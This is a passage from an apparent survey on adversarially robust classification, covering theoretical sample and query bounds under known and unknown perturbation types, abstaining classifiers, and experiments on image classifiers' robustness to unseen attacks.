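Suppose there are 1,024 possible thresholds. In each round, the opponent picks an input in the middle of the remaining thresholds and declares the learner's guess wrong, whatever it is. This halves the remaining thresholds, so the opponent can force ten mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving the range forever, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Random samples avoid this problem because they rarely fall close to the threshold.

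### When the learner knows the type

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that, for some classes H of VC dimension 1, every method that outputs a member of H can fail to learn robustly. Such methods include picking a classifier in H that withstands every permitted change to the training examples, which adversarial training attempts in practice. They also found a method that succeeds by combining several members of H, but the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension d.

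Two papers removed this extra sample requirement. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved that about d/ε samples are enough for any known type in the realizable case. Up to a constant factor, this is the number needed without an attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved the matching result for the agnostic case, where about d/ε² samples are enough. These are worst-case bounds over all data distributions, so on a particular distribution, robust learning can still require more samples than learning without an attacker.

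In the realizable version, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner finds, for every subset of the training examples, a classifier in H that is robust on that subset, then takes a majority vote of these classifiers. We can estimate the error by removing one example, running the learner on the rest, and checking whether an attacker can fool the vote on the removed example. If this happens for q of the m examples, we can fix one change that fools the vote for each of the q. At least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong on the change, while every classifier trained with the example is right.

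Therefore, at least 1/16 of all subsets produce classifiers that misclassify at least q/5 of these changed inputs. Each such classifier's errors identify at least q/5 examples that its subset left out. Only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets leave out any particular q/5 examples, and a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (eq/d)^d error patterns on q inputs. These bounds are compatible only if q is at most 60d, so the error rate is at most about 60d/m.

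Going through every subset is impractical, so Montasser's version trains on about d* random samples of the training data, where d* is the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers exchange roles. For some classes of VC dimension d, d* is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d = 10. Montasser also proved that for such classes, a learner that can train a robust classifier fewer than d* times may fail, however many training examples it has.

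These results also apply to some cases where the perturbation type is uncertain. As in the compatibility condition, the learner can combine all the types in the class into a single known type, under which an input is reachable from x if any of the original types can reach it. If some classifier in H is robust under this combined type, the learner can train for it with the usual d/ε samples. In the realizable case, uncertainty can therefore make learning harder only if H has a classifier that is robust under the true type but none that is robust under all the types at once.

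### Learning an unknown type from attacks

If the learner knows nothing about the perturbation type, samples alone cannot help, because they do not show which changes the attacker can make. Montasser and colleagues therefore gave the learner a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a permitted perturbation of the example that the classifier mislabels or certifies that none exists.

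Their simplest algorithm feeds these attacks to an online learner, a program that updates its classifier after each mistake:

1. Go through the training examples and query the oracle about each one.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a changed input, give it to the online learner with the correct label and continue with the updated classifier.
3. Stop after a complete pass in which the oracle finds no attack.

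Every attack is a mistake by the online learner, so in the realizable case the number of attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, lit. With 1,024 thresholds and 1,000 training examples, for instance, there are at most ten attacks, so the algorithm makes at most eleven passes and 11,000 queries. In general, it needs about (lit + log(1/δ))/ε samples and about lit queries per sample, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

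Many classes have a much larger Littlestone dimension than VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues therefore gave a second algorithm whose sample size depends only on d and d*. Its number of queries, however, is lit multiplied by a factor exponential in d and d*. Montasser's 2026 result makes that factor polynomial. The improved method uses the simple algorithm to find each voting classifier, which takes at most lit attacks per classifier.

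The learner cannot avoid these queries. For n thresholds, Montasser and colleagues constructed a set of perturbation types for which the learner needs about log n queries to find the true one, even if it knows the data distribution exactly. For an arbitrary class, their lower bound is only of order log log of the Littlestone dimension, but this still grows without limit as the dimension grows. A class is therefore robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. A learner that knows the perturbation type needs about 1/ε samples to learn thresholds on the real line, but if it doesn't know the type, no finite number of samples and queries is always enough.

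In the agnostic case, the simple approach guarantees only about twice the best possible robust error. Montasser and colleagues show how to get within ε of the best possible error, but their bound on the number of queries is then exponential in the number of samples.

A learner can query an oracle during training only if the perturbation type already exists, so this setting excludes an attacker who picks a metric afterwards. Montasser and colleagues' online version comes closer, because the attacker sees the current classifier and attacks it on a stream of new examples. After each successful attack, the learner sees the changed input and its true label and updates the classifier. The number of successful attacks is again at most the Littlestone dimension. The proof requires only that one classifier in H labels all the submitted inputs correctly, so the attacker could switch metrics between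 attacks.

Real attack programs sometimes miss attacks that exist. For such a program, Montasser and colleagues propose releasing the first classifier that withstands enough attacks in a row. With a Littlestone dimension of 10, withstanding about 700 gives 99% confidence that the program will succeed on at most 1% of new examples. The learner goes through at most eleven classifiers, so it needs at most about 7,700 attacks in total. But the guarantee applies only to that program, and a stronger one may succeed far more often.

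### Types that can be ordered by strength

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) studied the case between a known perturbation type and a wholly unknown one. The learner knows a class of types that contains the true one, much as the defender in the encrypted problem knows the admissible metrics.

Lechner and colleagues order perturbation types by their ability to change the labels that classifiers in H assign. Type u₁ is at most as large as u₂ if, for every classifier in H and every input x, whenever u₁(x) contains a point that the classifier labels differently from x, u₂(x) does too. This holds if u₁(x) is contained in u₂(x) for every x, so balls of different radii in a single norm form an ordered family.

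One perturbation type can also be larger than another in this order without containing it. Suppose u₁ lets the attacker increase a number by exactly 1, while u₂ allows any increase of at most 1.5 except exactly 1. Neither contains the other, but any threshold that separates x from x + 1 also separates x from x + 1.5, so u₂ is larger for thresholds.

In the realizable case, samples alone are enough to learn any class H of finite VC dimension when the perturbation types form one ordered family. The learner finds the largest type under which some classifier in H is robust on the training examples, and trains for that type. This type is at least as large as the true one, because some classifier in H is robust under the true type.

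This strategy fails in the agnostic case. In a counterexample from Lechner and colleagues, a quarter of the data is at an input of class 1 and the rest is at an input of class 0. A third input between them never occurs naturally. An attacker can move only the class 1 data to this third input under the smaller perturbation type, but can move both classes there under the larger type.

| Label for the middle input | Robust error under the smaller type | Robust error under the larger type |
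|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The best label for the middle input is 1 under the smaller perturbation type and 0 under the larger one, and the learner cannot tell from any number of samples which type is the true one. It can find out with one query to an attack oracle, by submitting a classifier that labels the middle input 1 and asking whether the attacker can fool it on the class 0 examples.

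Lechner and colleagues use the same idea for any ordered family. They take each subset of the training data that some classifier can fit robustly and find the largest perturbation type for which this is possible. They sort the subsets by that type, then use the oracle to find the true type's place in the list by binary search. With m samples there are at most 2^m subsets, so the search takes about m steps of at most m queries each. The number of queries does not depend on the Littlestone dimension, so the method works even for thresholds on the real line.

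### Several families, and an example on the line

Suppose the defender knows neither the norm nor the radius. Within each of the four possible norms, the balls around a point are nested by radius, but a ball in one norm need not contain or be contained in a ball in another.

For k ordered families in the realizable case, Lechner and colleagues train one classifier per family. At least one is robust under the true perturbation type, but the learner can't tell which. The k classifiers form a class with Littlestone dimension at most log₂ k, so the oracle results for completely unknown perturbation types apply to them.

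When k is small, a simpler method needs far fewer queries than Lechner and colleagues' method. The learner can use the oracle to test each classifier on fresh examples and keep the one that fails least often. With k = 4 and both ε and δ equal to 0.01, this takes about 2,400 queries, compared with about 12 billion in their bound, ignoring constants in both. Their method needs fewer queries when k is very large, because its query count depends on log k.

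Without an oracle or abstention, robust learning can fail even when there are only two possible perturbation types. In Lechner and colleagues' example on the real line, half of the data is at −3 and belongs to class 1, and half is at 3 and belongs to class 0. The attacker can move an input on the left by up to a, and one on the right by up to b. The table compares two choices of a and b.

| Radii | Reachable from −3 | Reachable from 3 | Thresholds that work | Label that 0 must get |
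|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 1 | −7 to 1 | 2 to 4 | between 1 and 2 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 4 | −4 to −2 | −1 to 7 | between −2 and −1 | 0 |

Each pair of radii alone has a perfectly robust threshold. But the point 0 must get label 1 under the first pair and label 0 under the second, so the compatibility condition fails. Every classifier, whatever its size, therefore has robust error of at least ½ under one of the pairs.

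With only these two pairs, a learner with an oracle could identify the true one in one query. To defeat such a learner, Lechner and colleagues consider all pairs of radii with a + b = 6, where the two reachable intervals meet but do not overlap. The only threshold that works is then a − 3, because any other lets the attacker fool the classifier on one of the two classes. Each query can narrow the range of possible values of a, but no finite number of queries determines a exactly.

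The difficulty disappears if the intervals leave a gap. Suppose the learner knows that a + b is at most 5. The thresholds that work then form an interval at least 1 wide, somewhere between −3 and 3. The learner tries 0 first, and if it fails, the oracle shows whether the working thresholds are above or below it. By trying the middle of the remaining range each time, the learner finds a working threshold in at most three attempts.

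Learning with tolerance uses a similar gap more generally. The learner must be robust at radius r, but its error only has to match that of the best classifier in H at the slightly larger radius (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, fit a single classifier robustly at the larger radius. They then label each new input by the majority of that classifier's labels within a distance γr. If the attacker has moved an example by at most r, this neighbourhood lies within the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around the original example. The vote removes errors that affect only a small part of the neighbourhood.

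The number of samples this takes grows linearly with the VC dimension, but also depends on γ and the number of input dimensions. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extends learning with tolerance to arbitrary metric spaces. As Montasser points out, the new bound of d/ε does not depend on γ or the input dimension, so tolerance no longer saves samples in the realizable case. Ashtiani and colleagues' method still has the advantage of training one classifier instead of about d*. Tolerance does not resolve the conflict at 0 in the example on the line, because the two perturbation types still require opposite labels there.

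### Answering only when the classifiers agree

A classifier that may abstain can handle both pairs of radii. It combines two thresholds, one that works for each pair, such as 1.5 for (4, 1) and −1.5 for (1, 4). If both thresholds give an input the same label, the classifier returns that label, and otherwise it abstains. Here it returns 1 up to −1.5, returns 0 above 1.5 and abstains in between. It labels −3 and 3 correctly, and under either pair the attacker can make it abstain but cannot make it return a wrong label.

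Lechner and colleagues do not penalise a classifier for abstaining on a changed input, but they count abstaining on an unchanged input as an error. This is close to weak robustness in the encrypted problem, where detecting tampering is also enough.

Their method for k ordered families follows the same pattern and needs no oracle. The learner trains one classifier for each family and answers only when all k agree. One of them is robust under the true perturbation type, with some small error. The combined classifier never contradicts that one, so an attacker can produce a wrong label only where the robust classifier also fails. The combined classifier abstains on some ordinary inputs, but only on those that at least one of the k classifiers gets wrong, and each classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs.

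A majority vote over the same classifiers would have no such guarantee. If the attacker's change is small in one of four norms, the other three classifiers may all be wrong and outvote the one trained for that norm. Agreement requires only one classifier to be right, while a vote requires more than half. The encrypted problem has a similar difference, with u + 1 keys for a classifier that may abstain and 2u + 1 for one that must answer. Voting does work in Montasser's and Hanneke and Shaeiri's methods because the learner trains every voter for the same perturbation type.

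If each of the k classifiers has an error of at most η, they disagree on at most a fraction kη of ordinary inputs, so the total error is at most (k + 1)η. Lechner and colleagues add up the disagreements between all pairs, which gives a bound of (2k² + 1)η. For four norms and a target total error of 5%, each classifier can have an error of up to 1% under the simpler bound, but only 0.15% under theirs.

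Agreement can work even when the learner knows nothing about the perturbation type. The learner answers only if all the classifiers in H that fit the training data agree. If H contains a robust classifier for the true type, that classifier fits the data, so the learner's answers never contradict it. For thresholds, the learner abstains between the largest training input of class 1 and the smallest of class 0. With m samples, a new ordinary input falls into this gap with an average probability of at most 2/(m + 1), so 199 samples keep the average abstention rate at or below 1%. Without abstention, no finite number of samples and queries would be enough.

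How well this works for other classes depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. It is the smallest number such that, for every r, the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs all agree with each other except on at most a fraction θr of inputs. For thresholds, θ is at most 2, because the inputs on which they disagree lie in a strip of probability r on each side of the best threshold.

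The next table gives Lechner and colleagues' bounds without constants, where L stands for log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ).

| Possible types | Help beyond samples | Samples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordered family, realizable | none | d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε | 0 |
| One ordered family, agnostic | attack oracle | d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε² | square of the number of samples |
| k ordered families, realizable | attack oracle | d·2^d·log(k/δ)/ε + L/ε² | (L/ε²)² |
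| k ordered families, realizable | abstention | d·2^d·k²·log(k/δ)/ε | 0 |
| Every type, realizable | abstention | θ²·(d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 0 |

The factor 2^d comes from the 2019 method for known types. Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument for the realizable case should remove it, although neither paper states this. Their proof only requires each voter to be robust, under the true type, on the examples it trained on. A classifier trained for the largest type that its examples allow is. For d = 10, this would reduce d·2^d = 10,240 to d = 10 in the rows for realizable ordered families.

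### Arbitrary test inputs

For some simple classes, requiring every classifier that fits the training data to agree makes the learner abstain almost everywhere. One example is the class of classifiers that assign label 1 inside some interval on the line and label 0 outside it. If all the training examples have label 0, a small enough interval around any new input contains none of them, so some fitting classifier labels that input 1 and the learner abstains.

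In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) solved this problem by giving the learner the unlabelled test inputs along with the training examples. The training examples come from a distribution P, but an attacker may choose any test inputs, including ones unlike those from P, so there is no perturbation type to specify. For every class of finite VC dimension, they guarantee low rates of wrong answers on the test inputs and of abstention on inputs from P.

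Their algorithm, which Montasser (2023) also describes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, first trains a classifier h. It then searches H for classifiers that agree with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagree with it on many test inputs, and it abstains wherever one of them differs from h. In the interval example, if a few ordinary test inputs are scattered along the line, the algorithm doesn't abstain on them. But if the attacker puts a thousand test inputs into one gap between training inputs, an interval over that gap disagrees with h on all of them, so the algorithm abstains on them. Up to logarithmic factors, both error rates can be about √(d/n) for n training examples, or 1% for d = 10 and n = 100,000.

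Montasser and colleagues point out that the guarantee allows the algorithm to abstain on most test inputs if they are adversarial. It is therefore of little use to a defender who has to label altered inputs. But according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee against arbitrary changes in the input distribution requires either structural assumptions or the option to abstain.

Test inputs may also arrive one at a time, with the attacker inserting arbitrary inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the learner for every wrong label, but penalizes abstaining only on ordinary inputs. The learner is never told which inputs the attacker inserted, though their true labels still follow some classifier in H.

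If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can make at most on the order of d·log T mistakes on T inputs while abstaining on at most two ordinary inputs on average. For thresholds and a million inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' bound is 48 mistakes. If the learner could not abstain, an attacker could force mistakes indefinitely, because thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

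A learner that doesn't know the distribution has to trade mistakes for abstentions. When the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance, the number of mistakes and the number of abstentions can both be of order √(dT), or about 1,000 each for thresholds and a million inputs. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. They achieve nearly the same trade-off for some structured classes, including linear classifiers, when the attacker reacts to the learner's answers.

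### Model size

None of these bounds limits the size of the model. For thresholds, a learner that answers only when all the classifiers that fit the training data agree needs to store two numbers. For a general class, the simplest implementation stores the entire training set and checks for each new input whether those classifiers agree. Döttling and colleagues' limit on model size would rule out this implementation. A class can therefore need few samples but a large model, and a large model cannot make up for samples or queries that leave the true perturbation type undetermined.

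## Experiments on perturbations absent from training

Experiments on image classifiers show how far robustness under one metric carries over to another. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program perturbs the training images to fool the current network, and the network learns to label the perturbed images correctly. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after an attack. An attack can miss perturbations that would have fooled the network, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

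### A digit classifier that resists noise

In 2017 Madry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Their attack used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error and brings it back within the limit whenever it goes over. They also invited other researchers to attack the network under the same limit.

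Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit. Their attack is designed to keep the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, small, so it tends to make large changes to a few pixels. They designed the changes to fool three undefended networks and then tested them on the defended one. The table gives results for 1,000 test images, with distances averaged over the successful attacks. At the higher confidence setting, the attack continues until the undefended networks misclassify the image with greater confidence.

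| Attack | L1 norm | Largest change to a pixel | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-based, low confidence | 19 | 0.80 | 39.9% |
| L1-based, higher confidence | 34 | 0.97 | 94.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, maximum norm | 271 | 0.8 | 99.9% |

A total change of 34 is equivalent to flipping 34 of the 784 pixels between blank and ink. The attack's largest change to a single pixel is far above 0.3, the limit the defence was designed for, so the attack doesn't show that the defence fails within that limit. But the L1-based changes were less visible than gradient-descent noise with a similar largest change, so the maximum norm was a poor guide to what people would notice.

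Sharma and Chen also retrained the network at larger budgets. At 0.3 its robust accuracy was 91%, but at 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered images. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network was probably labelling every image a 1. They concluded that adversarial training fails above 0.3.

This was a failure of one training procedure, since Tramèr and colleagues describe a network from 2019 with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. At 0.5, no training procedure could succeed, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

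### A model in which two perturbation types conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for a simple statistical problem, no classifier can resist both small changes in the maximum norm and small changes in the L1 norm. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise;
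- each of x₁, …, x_d follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

For example, let p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 3, so that η = 0.03. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the class. But the sum of all the weak features has mean 300 or −300, depending on the class, and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

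An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. This moves the mean of their sum from 300 to −300 but leaves the sign of x₀ unchanged. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but can move the sum by at most 2. A classifier that uses only x₀ is therefore 95% accurate under the maximum-norm attack, and one that uses only the sum is about 99.9% accurate under the L1 attack.

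The next table shows why no classifier can do well under both.

| Altered input | Strong feature | Mean of each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Class +1, after the maximum-norm attack | +1 with probability 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Class −1, after the L1 attack | +1 with probability 0.95 | −0.03 |

The two kinds of altered input have the same distribution but different true classes, so a classifier's accuracies on them add up to at most 100%. Swapping the classes gives another such pair. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least ½, so no classifier does better than one that gives every input the same label.

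This problem violates the compatibility condition, so a larger model or more data cannot help, but abstention can. A classifier that answers only when x₀ and the sum agree abstains on about 5% of ordinary inputs and gives a wrong label at most about 5% of the time under either attack.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for the maximum norm combined with small rotations and shifts. They place the features on a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier can resist this by ignoring those positions, but that leaves only the weak features, which the maximum-norm attack reverses. The average error is at least ½ minus a term of order 1/√N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

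Real images are much more complicated than this model, and Tramèr and Boneh do not treat the model as evidence that robustness is impossible in practice. They trained networks to test the conflict directly.

### Training on several types together

For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh ran one attack of each type and trained the network on the most damaging result. They tested the networks on 1,000 images, letting the attacker choose the most damaging type for each image. The maximum-norm budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10. Rotations went up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels, and the L1 budget for CIFAR-10 was 2000/255, or about 7.8.

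The table gives robust accuracy against this attacker. Each specialist network is tested against its own attack, and the ceiling is the lower of the two accuracies. A single network could reach this ceiling if the two perturbation types did not conflict.

| Attacks | Trained on maximum norm only | Trained on the other type only | Trained on both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm and rotation with shift | 0.2% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
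| CIFAR-10, maximum norm and rotation with shift | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm and L1 norm | 16.4% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

Most of the specialists fail almost completely when the attacker can use the other type. Training on both types recovers most of the accuracy, to within 5 to 8 percentage points of the ceiling. The conflict is therefore much milder than in the statistical model. Most images withstand either both types or neither, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

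Training failed more seriously on MNIST when a single network was trained against the maximum, L1 and Euclidean norms together, with budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2. Networks trained against one norm each resisted that norm well, but the combined network reached only about 52% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and Boneh attributed part of this failure to the attack program used in training.

The network had learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in an MNIST image are blank, and a maximum-norm attacker can't raise them above the threshold. An attacker limited by either of the other two norms can raise a few pixels much further. But gradient descent starts with small steps, and changes below the threshold don't affect the output, so there is no gradient to follow. The network therefore seemed robust during training. Attacks that use only the network's outputs exposed the weakness.

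In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter responded with a method called multi steepest descent. At each step of an attack, it tries a move under every norm and keeps the most damaging one, so the attack can switch norms partway. They compared their networks with Tramèr and Boneh's published results but ran their own attacks without random restarts because they believed the earlier evaluation had used none. Tramèr and Boneh in fact report 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Restarts strengthen an attack, so the comparison favours the newer method.

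An attacker can also mix types, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. This reduced the robust accuracy of networks trained on both types from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. A network trained on several types can thus still be vulnerable to a combination of them. Mixing the maximum and L1 norms had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that mixing these two norms gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

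Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges, so a program could look for these and pass the image to the matching specialist. Tramèr and Boneh calculate that this would reach the best possible accuracy averaged over the two types, though not necessarily against an attacker who picks the worse type for each image. When a classifier can identify the perturbation type from the input, the hidden-metric game becomes similar to the late-reveal game.

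### Robustness to changes that matter

A network can also fail in the opposite way from those so far, by ignoring changes that it should react to. For example, a classifier that first rounds every pixel of an MNIST image to black or white withstands most small changes in brightness. But the rounding can also make an image that people read as a 4 identical to an image of a 1.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that alter an image's true class. For each test image, their program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other classes until it found a close match. It then altered the test image to look more like that match. When measuring the size of a change by the number of pixels changed, it also discarded groups of changes that did not seem necessary for the new digit.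 These edits changed about 26 pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled a sample of the edited images. Their labels differed from the original for 55% of the edits that changed few pixels and 21% of the edits that stayed within 0.3 in the maximum norm.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested several networks on the edited images whose human label had changed. On the edits that changed few pixels, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 54% of the time. Agreement fell to 38% for a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels, and to 27% for one trained under the Euclidean norm. But a network trained under the maximum norm reached 56%, so robust training did not always reduce agreement. On the maximum-norm edits, the undefended network also got every image wrong, so those results don't show that robust training does harm.

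Tramèr and colleagues' follow-up study gave clearer evidence. Networks that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on such edits. Even networks trained with a maximum-norm budget below 0.1 did worse on them than undefended networks.

They also raised the budget to 0.4 and attacked the network that had the 87% guarantee. People changed their label for 37% of the edits made by the program and 88% of those made by hand. The network agreed with people on 60% of the program's edits and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee explains this result, because it requires the network to keep the original label for most images under any edit within the budget, even one that produces a different digit.

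Photographs have the same problem. Jacobsen and colleagues show a picture of a tennis ball with nearly invisible noise of Euclidean size 24.3. Replacing the ball with a strawberry is a smaller change, of size 23.2. A network that is robust to every change up to size 24.3 must therefore give the strawberry picture the tennis ball's label.

A defender can prepare for an unknown metric by training against many kinds of changes, but only up to a limit. With each metric added, the network learns to ignore more changes, and some of those may alter the true class.

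### Attacks that the defender has not seen

Instead of training on a longer list of attacks, researchers can keep some attacks back for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They measured robustness to six unforeseen attacks, so called because the defender is not supposed to train on them:

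- L1 changes to the pixels;
- elastic warping, which moves nearby pixels together;
- changes to the frequencies that the JPEG format uses to compress an image;
- artificial fog;
- artificial snow;
- Gabor noise, which covers the image with striped patterns.

The attack program optimises the fog and snow to make the network misclassify images. Random fog and snow had little effect on the classifiers, but the optimised versions caused them to make errors with high confidence. Light optimised snow impaired them more than heavy random snow did.

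Accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, because 40% may be poor against weak fog but excellent against severe warping. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with networks trained on the attack being tested. They add up the network's accuracies at six strengths of the attack, divide by the sum of the best accuracies that the attack-trained networks reach at the same strengths, and multiply by 100. A score of 50 means that the network's total is half the total of those best accuracies.

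The table shows scores for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained under the maximum norm at different budgets. The last column is the average over the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score under maximum norm | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
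| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training under the maximum norm helps against other attacks, but only up to a certain perturbation budget. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 still improves robustness under the training norm but reduces it against the unforeseen attacks, so a defender who tested only under the training norm would choose too large a budget. Training under the Euclidean norm gave the best result, with a score of 50.7 and 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images. Kang and colleagues found it hard to improve on this result by training on additional attacks.

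*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranked defences by their worst result as well as their average, because an average can hide an attack that defeats the network completely. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in total. The types were changes under the L1, Euclidean and maximum norms, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic warping, two kinds of JPEG change, and changes limited by the perceptual distance LPIPS. None of the networks had trained on all nine types.

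Their main measure is the competitiveness ratio:

100 × (network's accuracy under an attack) / (specialist's accuracy under that attack)

The specialist is a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, trained on that attack. If a network has 30% accuracy under the attack and the specialist has 60%, the network's ratio is 50%. Dai and colleagues report the average and lowest ratios across all the attacks.

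The best average was 67.76, from a network trained under all three norms. A network trained only under the Euclidean norm, with a million additional synthetic images, reached 65.44. But the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. A specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every network had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under at least one attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score at least 10 on the worst-case measure and rank first.

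Spatial changes were generally the hardest to resist. The highest average ratio any network achieved was 38.48 against elastic warping and 50.35 against small pixel movements. Longer training raised the average over all attacks but lowered the worst case because of elastic warping. More training data also raised the average but left the worst case roughly unchanged. Enlarging the network did not reliably help.

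The worst-case ratio resembles the hidden-metric game in that one attack, selected after training, applies to all the images. The attacker in that game, however, can study the network and choose a metric outside the 180. The lowest accuracy on the list is therefore only an upper limit on a defence's accuracy against a freely chosen metric. The poor results show that 16 existing networks, trained on few or none of these attacks, did not resist all 180, but they don't prove that no network could.

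### Metrics based on human perception

A defender can also try to replace the list of attacks with a single metric that covers all changes people would overlook. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* by training networks on images changed within a limited LPIPS distance. This distance can be small between an image and a slightly shifted copy, even when many pixels differ.

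In tests by Dai and colleagues, this perceptual adversarial training came second in the worst-case ranking, with a ratio of 3.04. The top defence also used LPIPS and added a penalty from Dai's 2022 paper on unforeseen attacks. Perceptual training gave the best result against small pixel movements, which is consistent with the metric's tolerance of shifts. But its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.58%, compared with 88.87% for the network with the best average ratio. Training with one broad metric therefore made robustness more even across attacks, but the worst attack still defeated the network almost completely.

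In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025), Kamberov defines a metric directly from what people can tell apart. Two inputs are Doppelgängers if a person in a given context can't tell that they differ. Kamberov connects every such pair by an edge in a graph. If the shortest path between two inputs has d edges, their perceptual distance is d/(1 + d), so it is ½ for two different inputs that look the same and 1 if no chain of Doppelgängers connects them.

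Even with this metric, some problems have no robust classifier. Suppose people cannot distinguish two brightness levels that differ by less than 10%. Levels 100 and 200 look different, but a chain of eight steps, each too small to see, connects them. If a classifier labels 100 "dark" and 200 "bright", its label must change somewhere along the chain, between two levels that people cannot tell apart.

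Kamberov proves that a classifier that uses m labels and treats all Doppelgängers alike exists only if the inputs form at least m groups, where two inputs are in the same group if and only if a chain of Doppelgängers connects them. If chains connect all possible images, even a perfect model of human perception doesn't make perfect robustness possible.

The result is less damaging for robust accuracy on ordinary data, because it requires the classifier to be consistent on every possible input, including those halfway between two classes. If such inputs rarely occur, the classifier can change its label there and still be right on almost every ordinary image and its Doppelgängers. Kamberov's argument is about which classifiers can exist, so it doesn't estimate how robust a network trained with this metric would be.

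### Results from 2025

More recent experiments often start from networks pretrained on large image collections. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports tests of 40 such networks on six small datasets, including photographs of aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, as well as satellite images. The researchers adapted each network to each dataset using adversarial training with perturbations of at most 4/255 in the maximum norm. They used two training objectives and three ways of updating the network, which gave 1,440 configurations.

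The experiments tested robustness to 23 perturbation types. Twelve came from running four attack programs under each of three norms, with budgets of 4/255 for the maximum norm, 2 for the Euclidean norm and 75 for the L1 norm. The other 11 were common corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. The guide describes all the test perturbations as unseen, but the maximum-norm attacks use the same norm and budget as training.

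The best setup trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with the TRADES objective, which rewards correct labels on unaltered images and similar predictions on altered ones. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the six datasets and five kinds of test: unaltered images, the three norms and common corruptions. This average overstates robustness to changes absent from training because it includes unaltered images and the training norm. Results varied widely between datasets. The best setups exceeded 80% in every kind of test on the satellite images and on a collection of images of everyday objects.

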